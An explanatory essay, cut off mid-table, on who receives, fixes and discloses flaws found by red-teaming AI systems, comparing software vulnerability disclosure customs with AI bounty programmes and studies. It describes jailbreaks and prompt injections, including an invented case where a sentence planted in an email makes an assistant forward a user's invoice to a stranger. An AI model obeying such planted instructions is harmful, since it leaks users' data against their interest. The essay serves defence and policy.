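# Accountability for AI red-teaming findings: who acts on reported flaws and how they are disclosed

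## How red-team findings and software vulnerability disclosure work

Red-teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI companies and people outside them red-team chatbots, image generators and agents (AI systems that take actions, such as sending email or running code) before and after release. For a finding to protect anyone, someone has to receive it, judge it, repair the system and decide what to tell the public. There is no settled answer to who does this for AI systems. Software security has had a working, though much disputed, answer for about 25 years, and proposals about AI usually start from it.

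### Who does the testing

Company staff test models that nobody outside the company has seen, and they can report flaws directly to the engineers who could fix them. They generally need their employer's permission to publish. Contractors are specialist firms or individual experts, in fields such as chemistry or child safety, that a developer pays for a limited job. Their contract sets what they may test and what they may say afterwards.

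Government institutes test some models by arrangement with the developers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview this way and could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). These institutes can give advice and sometimes publish findings, but the UK's has no legal power to order a fix.

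Uninvited researchers, including academics, security professionals and hobbyists, test the public product as any customer could. Their only obligation to the developer is to follow the terms of service that every user accepts, and the developer has no obligation to them, even to reply, unless it has promised to.

### What they find

The broadest word for a finding is *flaw*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for reporting AI failures, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An *incident* is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper gives *vulnerability* and *hazard* the same definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference is that security professionals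 use the first word and safety engineers use the second. Computer security also has a narrower meaning for vulnerability, a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm. This meaning is more useful for deciding who must act, because it separates attacks from failures that need no attacker.

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might find a wording that gets a finished essay from an AI homework tutor trained not to provide one. A *universal* jailbreak works on many kinds of refused request. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows against its user's interest. For example, a hotel's web page might tell AI travel assistants to rank that hotel above all others, so that a traveller who asks for a fair comparison gets a biased one.

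Some harmful behaviour needs no attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of holiday photographs, and the agent deletes the only copies, mistaking them for duplicates. The agent's behaviour is a flaw and the loss of the photographs is an incident, but nobody exploited anything. A security team that receives such a report may reasonably wonder whether it is their responsibility. The tutor case raises a different doubt, because the pupil who broke the rule is also the one who benefits. Only the hotel case looks much like an ordinary attack on software, in which an outsider gains at the user's expense.

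### The steps of coordinated disclosure

In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has relayed reports between finders and software companies since 1988. Its handbook, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, reduces the process to two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?", which the finder repeats until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell. The usual process has six steps.

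The first is the **report**, in which the finder writes to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteer maintainers responsible for the product, and explains how to reproduce the problem. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and cyber authorities from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK issued guidance on receiving such reports (Jamison, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026), it advises vendors to publish a policy, accept reports from anyone, put contact details in a standard file on their website, and offer *safe harbor*, a promise that good-faith researchers will not face legal action. Many companies also run a *bug bounty*, a programme that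 pays outsiders for valid reports within a stated scope. In *Expanding Transparency*, Google pledges to respond promptly to reports made through its own programme and fix flaws in a sensible time, and asks in return for reasonable notice before a researcher publishes.

The vendor next **acknowledges** the report, confirming only that it has received it, ideally within two or three business days under CISA guidance. It then **triages** the report, deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is and who should handle it. CISA and its partners advise vendors to keep triage separate from customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue a report.

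The **fix**, or remediation, is any change that removes or reduces the flaw. In ordinary software, it is usually a patch. For an AI system, it may be retraining, a filter, narrower permissions or withdrawal of the product.

**Verification** means checking that the fix works. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, often went back and forth with a vendor several times before the two agreed on whether a bug was fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Users may also have to wait for a fix after it is ready. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which a chip supplier has a fix but the phone maker that uses the chip has not yet built it into a product, so the owner's phone still has the flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*,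 a public list of the team's reports, shows how little is known about when fixes reach users. In early November, only 11 of the 57 closed reports on the 2026 list gave the date when a fix first reached a user's device.

The last step is **publication**. The vendor, the finder or both issue an advisory on what is affected and what users should do. The flaw usually receives a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of known software vulnerabilities, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the list and CISA pays for it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that by April 2026 the list held about 327,000 records and 502 organisations could assign CVE numbers. Google will also publish the full text of reports that researchers submit to its bounty from 1 December 2026 and that earn $10,000 or more, no sooner than 30 days after the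 fix.

If a vendor never answers, the finder can publish after giving notice, or ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how CERT/CC checks the report, decides whether to take it on, tries to reach the vendor and plans publication. CERT/CC may turn down a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. On 17 September 2026, CISA replaced the system CERT/CC had used for much of this work with a platform that CISA hosts itself, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026).

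Two international standards codify the vendor's role in this process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports from outsiders and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work between those two steps, in which the vendor investigates a report, ranks it, and develops and tests a remedy.

### How the deadlines came about

Software vulnerability disclosure grew out of a dispute that predates computers. Nineteenth-century locksmiths argued over whether to keep the weaknesses of locks within the trade. In software, advocates of *full disclosure* wanted the details of a flaw published immediately, even if no fix existed. They argued that customers cannot demand a fix for a flaw they don't know about, and that attackers may already know about it. Vendors replied that publishing the details before a patch exists greatly helps unskilled attackers and is of no use to most users.

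CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise between the camps on Bugtraq, a mailing list where researchers published flaws. From 9 October 2000, it would disclose every vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. It would still withhold exploits, the code that shows how to use a flaw, according to Government Technology. A year later Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy", and the approach vendors preferred became known as "responsible disclosure". Microsoft later asked people to call it "coordinated disclosure", a term that does not imply that those who disagree are irresponsible.

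A disclosure deadline is a compromise that gives the vendor private time to work on a fix and assures the finder that this time will end. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends this arrangement on practical grounds, because without a dependable route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have no choice but to publish them to coerce the vendor.

That policy still set a 45-day period in June 2026. CERT/CC will publish earlier if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It also negotiates dates with vendors and does not promise to publish every report. It considers that anything shorter than 45 days "won't realistically help the problem", since a large organisation already finds 45 days hard to meet.

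When Google's Project Zero started in 2014, it gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Vendors and other researchers soon complained, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy*. After publishing Apple and Microsoft flaws on schedule, the team added a 14-day grace period for vendors about to release a patch, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported. From 2021 it followed a 90+30 rule. If a vendor released a patch within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch to publish the details, so that users had time to install it. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47 and disclosed on day 77.

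On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped that rule, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes 90 days after its report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, with no grace period and no extra month. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028, because AI tools have made it more likely that attackers will find the same flaw in the meantime. Flaws already under attack fall under a separate Google policy with a seven-day limit. Project Zero may also publish early if someone else has already done so or if the vendor asks it to. In rare cases, hardware flaws may still get longer. Since July 2025 the team has also named the vendor and product within about a week of reporting, without technical details. On 3 November 2026 it listed six reported flaws that were past their deadline and still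 unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

Anthropic will make a similar cut in January 2027, to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). These deadlines apply to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not to flaws in Claude.

### An example: a flaw in an email assistant

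In an invented case, a company called Larkmail sells an email assistant that runs on a language model from another company, Orrin. On Monday 2 March 2026, a university researcher using her own test accounts finds that a sentence planted in an incoming email can make the assistant forward the user's latest invoice to the sender. This is a prompt injection, and it is also a vulnerability because a stranger could exploit it.

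She reports it that day to the security address on Larkmail's website and says she will publish after 90 days, on 31 May. At this point she is responsible for giving Larkmail enough detail to reproduce the behaviour. The process can stall here if she finds no address or the wrong one. In 2026 Guillaume Valadon of the security firm GitGuardian found CISA's own cloud keys in a public repository. Nine of his notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a journalist asked about it, Help Net Security reports. AI researchers may find reporting harder. Longpre and colleagues found that many of those they spoke to did not know which reporting routes existed, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

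Larkmail's security team acknowledges the report on 4 March. Only Larkmail is responsible for doing this, and the 90-day period would have continued even if the message had ended up among the support tickets.

Triage takes until 13 March. Because a language model does not respond the same way every time, the team repeats the test twenty times, and the assistant forwards the invoice in seven of them. Larkmail's team judges this to be a vulnerability, switches off automatic forwarding on 17 March as a stopgap, and passes the report to Orrin, whose model followed the planted sentence. A report is probably most easily dropped at this stage. Larkmail could have closed this one as normal model behaviour, or each company could have left it to the other.

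On 24 April, Larkmail restores forwarding, but the assistant now asks the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. Orrin adds the case to its next model's training but gives no date. Larkmail is accountable for the product and Orrin for the model. Either company could have put new features ahead of its repair, and Orrin's repair may not work.

The researcher tests again and finds that the mobile app never received the safeguard. Larkmail updates the app on 12 May, and her retest on 15 May finds no problem. Larkmail was responsible for checking the repair, and the researcher had no obligation to do it. If she had lost interest, phone users would have stayed exposed even though the report was marked as fixed.

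On 31 May she publishes her account. Larkmail publishes an advisory, credits her and requests a CVE number. Larkmail could have stalled this step too, by fixing the assistant without telling anyone or by holding her to a confidentiality clause in its bounty terms.

A different deadline would have changed what attackers could read, and when. The dates below count from 2 March and assume no negotiated extension.

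| Deadline | Details become public | State of the repair that day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (Project Zero from January 2028) | 1 April | Forwarding switched off, no lasting repair |
| 45 days (CERT/CC) | 16 April | Forwarding switched off, no lasting repair |
| 60 days (Project Zero from February 2027) | 1 May | Safeguard on the web, mobile app exposed |
| 90 days (Project Zero now) | 31 May | Safeguard on both |
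| 90+30 (Project Zero until November 2026) | 11 June | Safeguard on both for 30 days |

The 60-day deadline is the worst for Larkmail's customers, even compared with the two shorter ones, because by then the stopgap was gone and the repair was incomplete. How much a deadline harms users depends on what protects them when it expires, and a patch is only one such protection.

### Three senses of accountability

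Accountability for Larkmail's flaw involves at least three questions. The first is who has a *duty to repair* it. That duty falls most naturally on whoever can change the system, which is Larkmail for the forwarding rule and Orrin for the model. The second is who has a *duty to tell* whom. Larkmail might have to inform Orrin, its customers, a regulator and eventually the public, and the researcher has to decide for herself what to publish. The third is *liability for harm*, or who pays if a stranger did collect invoices before 17 March, or through the mobile app between 24 April and 12 May.

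A company can meet one of these obligations and fail another. Larkmail could repair the assistant without telling anyone, which CISA and its partners advise against, or announce the flaw and leave it unfixed. Whether it owes a customer damages depends on the law where the customer lives, so it may be liable even if it acted promptly, or owe nothing even if it did not act at all. Coordinated disclosure in software is mostly a set of customs about who is told of a flaw and when. It presses vendors to make repairs chiefly through the threat of publication on a set date, and it leaves liability to courts and legislators.

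## The view that AI flaws should be reported like software vulnerabilities

Many people who test AI systems want developers to adopt nearly all of software security's customs, including disclosure deadlines. The idea predates ChatGPT. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 set of slides from the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, starts from the question of what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers.

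### The case for copying software

Security researchers and software vendors argued for decades before they settled on customs for reporting vulnerabilities. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) warn that AI flaw reporting could begin with the same hostility unless people carefully extend those customs to it. The customs are a bargain between researcher and vendor, and if either breaks it, the other has less reason to keep it next time. AI developers could try to work out their own bargain, but Longpre and colleagues judge AI flaw reporting to be decades behind software vulnerability reporting, and billions of people already use AI products.

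AI products are also software. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that a chatbot or an agent consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary code, and that an attacker targets whichever part is weakest. A company that handles reports about the code and reports about the model under different rules is making a distinction that attackers ignore. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI systems differ in kind from software and need their own coordination centres and bounties, because a borrowed structure could stifle a fast-changing field. They reply that the vulnerabilities do not differ in kind even if the systems do. This reply is convincing for a prompt injection, but less so for an agent that mistakenly deletes the only copies of someone's photographs, since no attacker is involved.

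Much of the case for this view rests on how AI developers handle reports now. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe how Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025. He wrote to the company's address for reporting model problems and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. The two write that even these developers, though they listen, dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to fix it and do not promise a fix. Both men are red-teamers who would gain from better channels, and one unanswered email proves little about an industry, though xAI's failure to follow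 up is hard to excuse.

Anthropic now runs one channel that works much like software vulnerability reporting. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, since Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly cut off access to the model. They also note that Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks is still closed.

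### Deciding what counts as a flaw

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem that arises from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Many AI failures do not fit this definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why with the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even thousands of such reports may require only an update to the training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter, however, is valuable. Bias raises a different problem, because a model can treat one group of people worse than another without anyone attacking it.

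Cattell and colleagues propose *coordinated flaw disclosure*, in which a flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition that also counts breaches of an unstated policy. Under the narrower definition, whether a behaviour counts as a flaw depends largely on the developer's *model card*, the document that describes a model's purpose and limits. The card would have to state what the system is for, with measurable claims where possible, and list the known problems that the developer does not expect to solve within about a year. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a claim that a malware detector misses no more than a tenth of malicious files on any large customer's data. Such a customer could report a flaw if the detector missed a third of its malicious files, but not if it missed a single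 file.

A reporter submits examples of the behaviour and argues that they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the examples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the stated intent and falls within scope. It may ask for more examples, or reject the report because those submitted are unrepresentative. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel.

This panel is the largest departure from software practice, although the CVE programme and the commercial bounty platforms also have ways to settle disputes. Cattell and colleagues want it because arguments over AI flaws are often statistical, and the vendor may hold the only data that could settle them. The panel could examine confidential data without passing it to the reporter. If the data did not refute the report, the panel would recognise the flaw and the vendor would have to start work on it.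 The vendor would also keep the examples from every accepted report and rerun them periodically, since a new version of a model can reintroduce an old flaw.

The weakness is that the developer writes the card, so a developer that claims little is accountable for little. Cattell and colleagues give the example of Mistral, whose card for a base model was too sparse for their process to work. They propose a "common use" clause, which adds a purpose to the card once enough people use the model for it, whether or not the developer planned for it. However, they don't say how many users are enough, and no developer has to adopt the clause or accept the panel.

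In August 2024, the organisers of an event at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried out much of this scheme. Participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, used together with WildGuard, a separate model that filters harmful requests and answers. McGregor and colleagues report that 495 people took part over two days and prepared 200 flaw reports. The model card made deliberately ambitious claims, such as that OLMo suited all common uses of a language model. Participants won money for good evidence against such a claim, and the developer might then change the card. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

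Most reports failed the first check. The typical hacker submitted one prompt that had produced one harmful answer, which is weak evidence of how often the system fails. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then produced so many one-off jailbreaks that the judges stopped the $50 payments by the end of the day. One participant, a security engineer, found both the original standard and the later change frustrating, but he kept going and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid. The judges also found their set-up more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system only prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, and OLMo did not always refuse.

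Accepted reports mostly changed the documentation. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented, and the panel amended the model card to exclude that use, though the model could still give the advice. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. They did not measure this effect, and a lawyer who files citations without checking them probably wouldn't read the model card. McGregor and colleagues expected the jailbreak reports to improve later versions of OLMo and WildGuard, but they call it an open question which flaws a vendor is responsible for mitigating.

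The exercise did not really test the independent panel either. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to mediate disputes, but staff of the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. Volunteers helped participants present their side.

### Getting a report to the right people

A researcher with good evidence still has to find the right recipient and fill in a form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and eight by bodies such as CERT/CC, CISA, Mozilla and the OECD. Only three allow the reporter to stay anonymous, eight share reports with other organisations, and nine allow public disclosure. The count of nine may overstate how easy it is to publish, because the closed bounties that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe forbid participants from disclosing a jailbreak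 without the developer's consent, even after it has been fixed.

The forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's bounty page, to 53, on the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location. Of these, most forms have a field only for the model's name. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, since this affects how urgently they must act, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

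Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including 14 academics and 9 employees of AI developers. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive reports wanted detail. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had already found. The result is FLARE-AI, an open-source form with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all.

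It begins with three yes-or-no questions, and the answers determine which further questions appear. Two of them are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. For the agent that deleted the photographs, the reporter would answer yes and then no, and would skip the questions about attackers. For a prompt injection that nobody has yet exploited, she would answer no and then yes, and would see them. The third question is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the ordinary process ends and the reporter sees directions to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gave guidance on this.

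When the reporter has finished, FLARE-AI produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Otherwise the system suggests recipients based on the affected model's name, such as the developer, a coordinator like CERT/CC and one or more incident databases. It then sends the report to all the recipients she selects at the same time, through an automated connection or by official email. This saves a lot of form-filling when a flaw affects several companies.

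Longpre and colleagues have left it to future work to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or more repairs. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it, which is encouraging, but emailing an official address, as Barton-Cooper did with xAI, does not guarantee action.

Making flaws easier to report creates more work for the people who review the reports. On 2 September 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about disclosure programmes for "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the post welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched, but warned that triage could be costly and that having a programme does not alone make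 a model safer. It advised developers to define the scope clearly, address known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and give every report a unique identifier so staff can track and reproduce it. Professional Security noted that developers also need sound basic security first, or they may mishandle the reports. The advice draws partly on the institute's experience of judging a public red-teaming competition.

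The OLMo judges would probably agree that judging reports takes a lot of work. They treated every report as a small peer review, and judging some of them required legal or chemical knowledge. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a company that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

### What each side owes the other

Sinha and colleagues think reporting fails when developers and red teams have no clear duties to each other. In ordinary cyber red-teaming, the organisation under test (the host) and the red team agree on *rules of engagement* before testing starts. These cover what the team may attack, which legal protections it has, and when it may publish. The table lists the duties Sinha and colleagues would carry over to AI.

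| Subject | Host | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Define the scope, the attackers to imitate and the results wanted | Advise from experience, then follow the rules and the host's priorities |
| Legal protection | Grant reasonable protection to good-faith testers | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds |
| Publication | Set a disclosure policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws in line with that policy |
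| Coordination | Settle who coordinates disclosure and keep the red team informed | Coordinate if responsible, otherwise ask about progress |

These duties do not include repairing the flaw, but Sinha and colleagues mention repair elsewhere. They say the red team must demonstrate the flaw and make a fair case for its seriousness, and the host must work with the team to develop and carry out mitigations. They set no deadline for mitigation and no consequence for a host that does nothing.

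The scheme also suits invited testers better than uninvited ones. A contractor can refuse to start work until the host agrees to a publication date, but a student who accidentally finds a jailbreak at home has no such leverage.

### Numbers and severity scores for AI flaws

AI flaws have received CVE numbers inconsistently. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, which relied on machine learning. CERT/CC published a note on the flaw, but it received no CVE number. A flaw in Proofpoint's email security system did get one, the first for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, even though an attacker would have needed many examples to build a useful copy of the model. Cattell and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the existing disclosure system had no precedents for judging such cases. Longpre and colleagues report that CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE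 have since begun to handle AI vulnerabilities as part of their normal work, and think that people reporting AI flaws could make much more use of these organizations.

Part of the difficulty is identifying exactly what the flaw is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its vulnerabilities are often harder to pin down than those in ordinary software, though they can be easy to exploit. An article published by the trade association techUK (2025) argues that the CVE process will not work for AI threats at all.

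Sinha and colleagues suggest getting round this by separating general kinds of flaw from particular cases. Software security already does so, listing the former in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and the latter in CVE. Prompt injection would be a class, like a CWE entry, and would stay open until someone finds a general fix. An email assistant that forwards invoices to strangers would be a particular case with its own number, which its maker could close by adding a safeguard. This seems the more sensible position, at least for flaws in a finished product. It helps less with a bias or a jailbreak in the underlying model, where there may be no single product to name.

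Severity is harder still to grade. Companies use numerical scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to decide which software vulnerabilities to patch first, but the same prompt injection may be harmless in a chatbot that can only talk and serious in one that can read a user's email. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC and the AI Security Institute listed how to grade bypasses whose deployment context is unknown among their open questions. Developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that a finding of the highest severity at one company may hardly interest another. Anthropic has published a severity framework for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but want standards bodies to turn such efforts into a single standard that no vendor controls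 and that covers other dangers as well.

### Reporting without repair

The main objection to this view is that a reporting form does not oblige anyone to fix anything. A developer can receive a FLARE-AI report, acknowledge it within two days, grade it fairly and leave the model unchanged. RSAC's *Coordinated Disclosure for ML* (2024), the abstract of a conference talk in favour of AI disclosure, begins, "Red teaming is a validation step, not an accountability mechanism." A critic could fairly say that a reporting form is not an accountability mechanism either. Better reporting might even backfire. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A company with that worry has a reason not to respond to reports.

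Supporters can reply that software security customs never obliged anyone to make repairs either, and rely instead on the threat of publication. By this argument, AI developers need to accept the publication deadline as well as the form. A reporter can already use FLARE-AI to send a flaw to CERT/CC, which may take the case and apply its 45-day limit. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further by creating an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, keep the finding private for a limited period, and then help the researcher publish it. It would also release figures on how long each model's repairs took.

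One case offers some evidence that a deadline can work for an AI flaw, though it can't settle the question. In 2023 a team including Google researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, and OpenAI patched the flaw. But Sinha and colleagues add that Google later released models with the same flaw. The deadline may have helped at OpenAI, but knowing about the flaw was apparently not enough to prevent it at Google, even though Google's own staff had helped find it.

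It would also be unreasonable to expect developers to fix every reported flaw. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, say that organisations need not address every risk that red-teamers identify. But they expect organisations to track the findings, rank them by risk, carry out mitigations and check that these cause no new problems. They call red-teaming without those steps "performative". It might therefore be fair to ask developers for a dated decision on each valid report, with reasons, and a right of appeal to someone outside the company. Neither FLARE-AI nor the OLMo exercise provided that.

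Even if a developer promises to repair a flaw by a certain date, it may be hard to hold the developer to that promise. Anyone can compare a patched program with the old version, but most consumer AI models run on the developer's own servers. Cattell and colleagues note that users of these models cannot see which version they have or reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. A researcher who retests may learn only that her old prompt no longer works. She would learn more from the periodic reruns that Cattell and colleagues propose, if the developer let outsiders see the results.

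## The view that the developer should decide what counts as a vulnerability

Giving every valid report a dated decision would help only if people agreed on which reports were valid. Most AI developers decide that themselves. They set the scope of their own bounties, judge the reports, set the payment and usually ask the finder to stay quiet until they have finished with the report. Developers argue that a programme built to collect security bugs is bad at handling the problems they exclude, but they don't generally claim that those problems are harmless.

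### The developers' case

In October 2023, Google announced rewards for bugs in its generative AI products. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, which the company wrote a year later, gives one of the fullest explanations for excluding jailbreaks. Google had excluded them for three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, so its impact is hard to assess. Google pays whoever reports a bug first, and it is hard to tell whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same bug. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any one model, so Google may never be able to remove them all.

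One argument is that a flaw isn't a vulnerability if it affects only the user's own session. This works well when a pupil talks an AI homework tutor into writing an essay. The pupil hasn't touched anyone else's account, so a security team that ranks reports by what a stranger could do to a victim would find no victim. The argument works badly when the answer itself is dangerous, because a model that gives someone instructions for a chemical weapon puts people outside the session at risk.

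Developers also argue that some abuse comes with any useful feature. Google's rules include a line to this effect, which Piao, Li and Woods (2025) used as the title of their study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. A model that can write fundraising emails for a charity can also write them for a fraudster, and it is hard to remove one ability and keep the other. Piao and colleagues compare this to spell-checkers, whose makers nobody expects to block the correction of abusive text. But a language model might add much more to abuse than a spell-checker, which adds very little. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer a more useful test, which excludes harmful uses of an AI product that are already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that is already online. This test depends on how much the product adds,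 so by itself it would not exclude a jailbreak that produced rare and dangerous knowledge. Google excluded such jailbreaks on other grounds.

OpenAI's original reason was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." It said this in its rules on Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts its bounty, and asked people to report such issues another way. Even if OpenAI is right, this is only a reason not to pay for each bug. Someone at the company still has to read each report and decide whether it calls for the "broader approach" that OpenAI said these issues often need.

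A more practical difficulty is reproducing reported problems. Google's reviewers sometimes could not do so even with a well-written report and a clear video. Closely related models respond differently, later tuning can make a problem vanish and return, and the same input may produce different answers. When reviewers can't reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behaviour appears only once in a hundred tries. In that last case, if each try is independent, a reviewer who tries twenty times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing. But an attacker who automates a hundred tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success, so a flaw can be hard to confirm and still easy to exploit.

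Developers also worry about volume. More than 4,500 researchers had signed up for OpenAI's bounty when The Record published *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Google received only about 140 reports on generative AI in its first year, and roughly one in six led a product team to make a change. Google says that rate is similar across its wider bounty programme, so the AI reports were apparently no worse than the rest. However, Google had already excluded jailbreaks, which might have been the most common kind of report.

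### What 264 vendors accept

Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh measured how common these positions are. They selected 264 vendors from lists of AI products in nine categories by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's reporting policy in the standard contact file on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through web searches. They found 168 policy documents, sorted the text under 15 headings such as scope and rewards, and closely analysed the 48 that mentioned AI flaws. Two researchers separately coded the same 100 passages and agreed on most of them. The team also traced how the 48 policies had changed up to August 2025.

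Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the team could find, not even a security email address. Another 40% ran a bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without payment, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 18% of all the vendors mentioned AI risks. Companies that make models did better, with 48% mentioning AI and only 8% lacking a channel. Among sellers of data science platforms, 68% had no channel, perhaps because attackers find these products harder to reach.

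The study sorts vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** These state how they treat AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, simply add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
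- **Silent (115 vendors).** These accept reports but have not updated their policies for AI. They may still act on an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, patched a prompt injection although its policy does not mention AI.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group consists of the 96 vendors with no channel and seven that explicitly refuse reports about AI.

The case for developer discretion depends on developers having thought about a type of flaw and decided where it belongs. In the restrictive group, only seven vendors had visibly done that. The other 96 had no address for reports of any kind.

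Among the policies that did mention AI, whether a flaw was in scope depended heavily on its type. The table shows how often these policies included or excluded each type.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
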